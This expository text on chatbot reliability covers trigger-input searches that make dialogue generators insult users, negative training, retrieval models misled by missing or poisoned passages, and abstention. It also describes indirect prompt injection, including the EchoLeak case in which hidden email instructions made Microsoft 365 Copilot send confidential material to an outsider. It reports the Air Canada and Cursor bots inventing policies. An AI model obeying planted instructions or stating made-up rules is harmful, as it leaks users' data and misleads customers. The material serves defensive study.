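These rates do not measure how often the generator would insult someone. In the Ubuntu test, a reply counted as a hit if the model gave every word in it a probability of at least about 1.7%, the average it gave to the words of real human replies. A four-word insult and the marker that ends it could count as a hit with a combined probability as low as 0.017⁵, or roughly one in 700 million. A hit is still worrying because it shows that the generator had not learned to make insults less likely than ordinary replies, but a customer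 who sent the trigger input would usually get a different reply.

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to steer a generator without access to its parameters. They trained a second model to take a desired reply and write a message likely to produce it. For a generator trained on Twitter conversations, they succeeded with around 80% to 100% of the desired replies, counting any reply whose embedding similarity to the desired one was 0.5 or more. That threshold is low, since the messages that had preceded these replies on Twitter already produced replies with an average similarity of 0.44 to 0.57, depending on length. The crafted messages raised the average to between 0.62 and 0.73. The desired replies were ordinary sentences such as "i was there", so the experiment measured general control over the generator rather than the risk of abuse.

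The 2020 experiment searched for messages that would make the generator use a chosen word. Within 50 rounds of search, it succeeded in 65% of cases for common words and 30% for malicious ones. The search took about 13 rounds on average for common words and 39 for malicious ones. It relied on the probabilities that the generator assigned to possible words, which a chatbot on a company's website would not normally display.

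All these experiments used small recurrent networks, and their success rates can't be applied to the large language models in current chatbots.

### Training a generator on what it should not write

*Negative training* uses the trigger inputs as lessons. For each offensive reply on a list, the program searches for a trigger input and then adjusts the generator to lower this loss:

loss = log P(offensive reply | trigger input) − λ log P(human reply | ordinary message).

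The first term makes the offensive reply less probable, and the second, weighted by λ, preserves the generator's ability to converse. After each pass, the program searches again because the adjusted generator may have new weaknesses.

He and Glass trained with a list of 500 offensive replies and tested with another 500 similar ones. They also tried adding 2,000 automatic rewordings to the training list. The table shows the share of offensive replies for which the search found a trigger input.

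| Conversations used in training | Listed replies, before | Listed replies, after | New replies, before | New replies, after | New replies, after training with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu support | 16.4% | 0% | 12.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Telephone calls | 27.8% | 3.8% | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Film subtitles | 40.7% | 5.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6.0% |

The rates for telephone calls are not comparable with the other two rows because they are based on a looser standard, which required only a high average probability across the reply.

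The training hardly changed the generator's ordinary behaviour. Its ten most probable replies to a message overlapped by more than 90% before and after. Early on, however, the generator began to avoid words such as "you" and "are" in harmless replies because they occur in so many insults. He and Glass had to exempt the most common words from the penalty.

The protection against new insults is probably narrower than the table suggests. The new replies were slight variations on the listed ones, such as "you are so stupid" for "you are stupid". The test also used the same search method as the training, so a better search might still find inputs that trigger insults.

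He and Glass used the same idea to reduce dull replies, penalising any reply that the generator sent too often. In a generator trained on telephone calls, the most common reply fell from 37.4% of all replies to 9.8%, almost exactly the human share. Human judges preferred the new replies in 36.4% of cases and the old ones in 18.3%, and saw no difference in the rest. But the retrained generator could still give irrelevant replies. When a speaker mentioned that some animals were long-haired, it replied that it had "been in a very very good shape".

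### Large language models with no relevant passage

A large language model writes far better than these generators, and in a RAG system it also gets passages to work from. Problems arise when those passages are irrelevant, incomplete, contradictory or at odds with what the model learned in training. These problems differ because the model's own knowledge helps with some and interferes with others.

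If the search finds nothing relevant, the chatbot's best reply is usually "I don't know." In the conversation tests described earlier, language models from 2024 often failed to say this and newer ones did better, so the older figures are a poor guide to a company's current options.

Giving a model retrieved passages can make it less likely to decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is welcome, since many of the passages contained the answer. But wrong answers were more common than refusals, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text may make a model more confident.

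One implication is that a chatbot should not always fill its prompt with the five nearest passages, however distant they are. If no passage reaches a minimum similarity score, a note that the search found nothing may work better than five irrelevant passages. The experiment compared prompts with and without passages but did not test such a note.

### Related passages that leave out the answer

A more common problem is a passage on the right subject that lacks the fact the customer needs. Suppose someone asks whether travel insurance covers their wife for skiing, and the search finds a page that says the policy covers skiing. The page is relevant and would score well on any similarity measure, but it doesn't mention partners.

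Joren and colleagues separate relevance from *sufficient context*. Passages give a question sufficient context if they contain enough information to support a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. This makes the definition usable in a live chatbot, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, but it also means that a false passage can count as sufficient.

In many standard tests, a large share of the questions come with too little evidence to answer them. In MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, the dataset's own passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. A low score on such a test therefore reflects gaps in the evidence as well as the model's ability.

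Even with insufficient context, the strongest models in the experiment answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from the models' training. Others were guesses on yes-or-no questions, which have an even chance of being right, or combined a missing fact from a passage with what the model had learned in training.

A company chatbot will probably not do as well. The test questions were about films, sport and other public topics covered widely online, whereas a language model's training data probably doesn't include a particular insurer's rule about partners. The data may include the rules of 20 other insurers, which is enough for the model to produce a convincing answer that is wrong for this insurer.

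Good evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer either. When the context was sufficient, the models still tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. Some of these errors came from failing to combine several facts or to do arithmetic, but in many cases Joren and colleagues could not tell what had gone wrong. They conclude that better retrieval alone can't solve the problem. When the context was insufficient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more often than Gemini and GPT-4o, but it also gave fewer correct answers.

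### Passages that disagree

When passages contradict each other, the context is insufficient under this definition unless it also contains something that resolves the contradiction. For example, if one page gives customers 14 days to cancel and another gives them 30, the model can't determine which applies unless there is more information, such as a note on the second page that the new period took effect in January. It is therefore worth adding dates and scope notes to the text of each passage, because a language model can use them even if they don't affect the embedding search.

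The best evidence on how models choose between conflicting passages comes from the poisoning experiments. Adding passages with the right answer made most attacks much less successful, but it helped less against a single planted passage worded as a correction. Both the number of passages on each side and their wording seem to matter. However, the added passages also pushed some of the planted ones out of the search results, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the model's choice between passages.

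An outdated help page has the company's own name and style and doesn't look suspicious, though it isn't written to be as persuasive as possible, as an attacker's planted passage is. Deleting the outdated page is more reliable than hoping the model will use its replacement.

### Passages that contradict what the model learned

A company usually wants its chatbot to follow the retrieved passage over what the model learned in training. If the model learned that a fee was 20 euros and the current price list gives 25, the chatbot should answer 25. The same behavior lets a planted or mistaken passage override a fact the model had learned correctly. No general setting can make a model follow every true correction and reject every false one, because the two may look alike.

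The poisoning results show that false passages often determine the model's answer. They don't show how often a false passage overrides a correct answer from the model's memory, because they mix questions the model could have answered from memory with ones it couldn't. One way to study such conflicts is to replace a name in a passage with a wrong one, or to have a language model write a passage that supports the wrong name. Joren and colleagues cite an experiment by Xie and colleagues that used both methods.

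The conflict can also mislead the people who test a chatbot. Joren and colleagues found answers marked wrong because the answer key disagreed with the retrieved source. If a company changes a rule and forgets to update its answer key, a chatbot that follows the new rule will appear to have got worse.

In practice, it is fairly clear that a narrow assistant should follow its knowledge base on prices, rules and products, because what the model learned in training is likely to be outdated or about another company. Whoever controls the knowledge base is then responsible for keeping it accurate.

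### Instructions inside a retrieved passage

A retrieved passage can contain instructions as well as false facts. In a RAG system, the model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages together as text. Developers can label the passages as reference material, but the labels are only text, and the model may still follow a command in a passage. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. Passages with instructions were among the most successful attacks in the poisoning benchmark.

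In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search could retrieve that email along with confidential material. The instructions could then make Copilot send some of this material to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

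Defences against instructions in retrieved passages include training models to prioritise the developer's instructions over retrieved text, marking that text clearly, and filtering out passages that look like commands. These defences lower the risk, but a model may still follow some instructions in the passages.

Limiting what the system can do is more dependable. A chatbot that reads only public help pages and can only display text can't leak secrets or change accounts. If it can also look up orders or issue refunds, ordinary code should check each action against the customer's permissions, so a manipulated model can't authorise anything by itself.

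### Air Canada and Cursor

Two public cases show that a chatbot's wrong answer can harm a company even when no one attacks the system. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page with that policy.

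In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

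In April 2025, the programming tool Cursor logged some users out when they switched between computers. An automated support assistant told one of them by email that a subscription covered only one device, but no such policy existed. The reply spread online, and some customers said they were cancelling. One of the company's founders apologised, said a security change had probably caused the logouts, and promised to label automated support emails.

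Neither case is evidence against embeddings. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the wrong reply could have been an outdated stored answer, a bad match or a generated sentence. Cursor's founder said the reply was an error by an AI support bot, but not whether the bot had searched any documents. But in both cases, the customer received a specific, plausible rule and could not easily tell that it was wrong.

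### What it costs to decline

Developers can make the chatbot decline whenever its evidence is insufficient. Suppose that for 100 such questions the model would otherwise answer 40 correctly, answer 45 wrongly and decline 15. These figures are invented, but 40% is within the range that Joren and colleagues found. Declining all 100 would prevent 45 wrong answers but lose 40 correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an insurer, where a wrong answer may do much more harm than a referral to staff, but not for a quiz.

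Joren and colleagues tried a more selective rule that combines the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right with a second model's judgement of whether the context is sufficient. A formula fitted to earlier answers turns the two into a single score, and the system declines to answer when the score is below a chosen threshold. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were right was 2% to 10% higher than when using the model's confidence alone.

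The gain comes with many refusals. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the improvement was more than 5% when the system declined about 30% of the questions. The sufficiency signal didn't help Gemma, a smaller model, on MuSiQue. The confidence estimate can also take a lot of computation. For models they ran themselves, the researchers generated 20 answers to each question and then asked the model five times whether the answer was right.

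Training a model to write "I don't know" was less successful. The retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer, and the Mistral model gave fewer correct answers as it declined more often.

### Checking the evidence and the citation

A sufficiency check evaluates the question and the passages before the model answers, while a *citation check* tests whether the passages support the finished answer. Joren and colleagues compared the two on 115 deliberately difficult, human-labelled cases, 62 with sufficient context and 53 without. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

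| Check | Looks at the answer? | Sufficient cases rejected (of 62) | Insufficient cases accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 8 | 7 |
| FLAMe, a smaller judging model | No | 4 | 10 |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the passages imply the answer | Yes | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer's exact words | Yes | 15 | 7 |

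If 900 of 1,000 questions have sufficient passages, the best of these checks would reject about 58 of those 900 and accept about 8 of the other 100. TRUE-NLI would accept only about 6 of the 100, but it would reject nearly 250 of the 900. A company's questions are probably easier than these 115, and current models should judge more accurately, so the actual error rates may be lower.

The last two rows are only a rough guide to citation checks, because the researchers used the answer key rather than chatbot-written answers. Some of the rejections may have been right. For example, if two people share a name and the answer key refers to one while the passages describe the other, the passages don't support the key.

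Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page but still gave a wrong answer. A citation check that compared the reply with that page could have helped. Such a check would not help when the page itself is wrong, because an answer copied faithfully from an outdated or planted passage would pass.

### Handing the conversation to a person

A refusal is much less annoying if someone else can help. With the middle threshold from the earlier example, staff would receive 105 of every 1,000 messages, including 45 that the knowledge base could have answered. That may be acceptable for a small company, whose staff can learn from those 45 messages which wordings to add. At a service with a million messages a day, staff would receive 105,000 daily.

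Some systems bring in a person when they detect signs of trouble. The Indian reminder service described earlier did this when its generator had written too many replies or apologies in a row. Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues use a wider set of cues in *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*, drawn from the customer's behaviour, the bot's replies and the interaction between them. They worked with logs from two commercial systems.

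These signals help detect a bot that misunderstands people or repeats itself, because customers then complain or rephrase. They are much less useful when the bot invents a fluent answer, because a customer who receives a clear and polite reply has no reason to complain. Moffatt discovered the error only when he applied for his refund. A company can catch some of these cases by sending certain subjects, such as refunds and cancellations, to staff regardless of the bot's confidence, and by having someone read a random sample of the conversations that seemed to go well.
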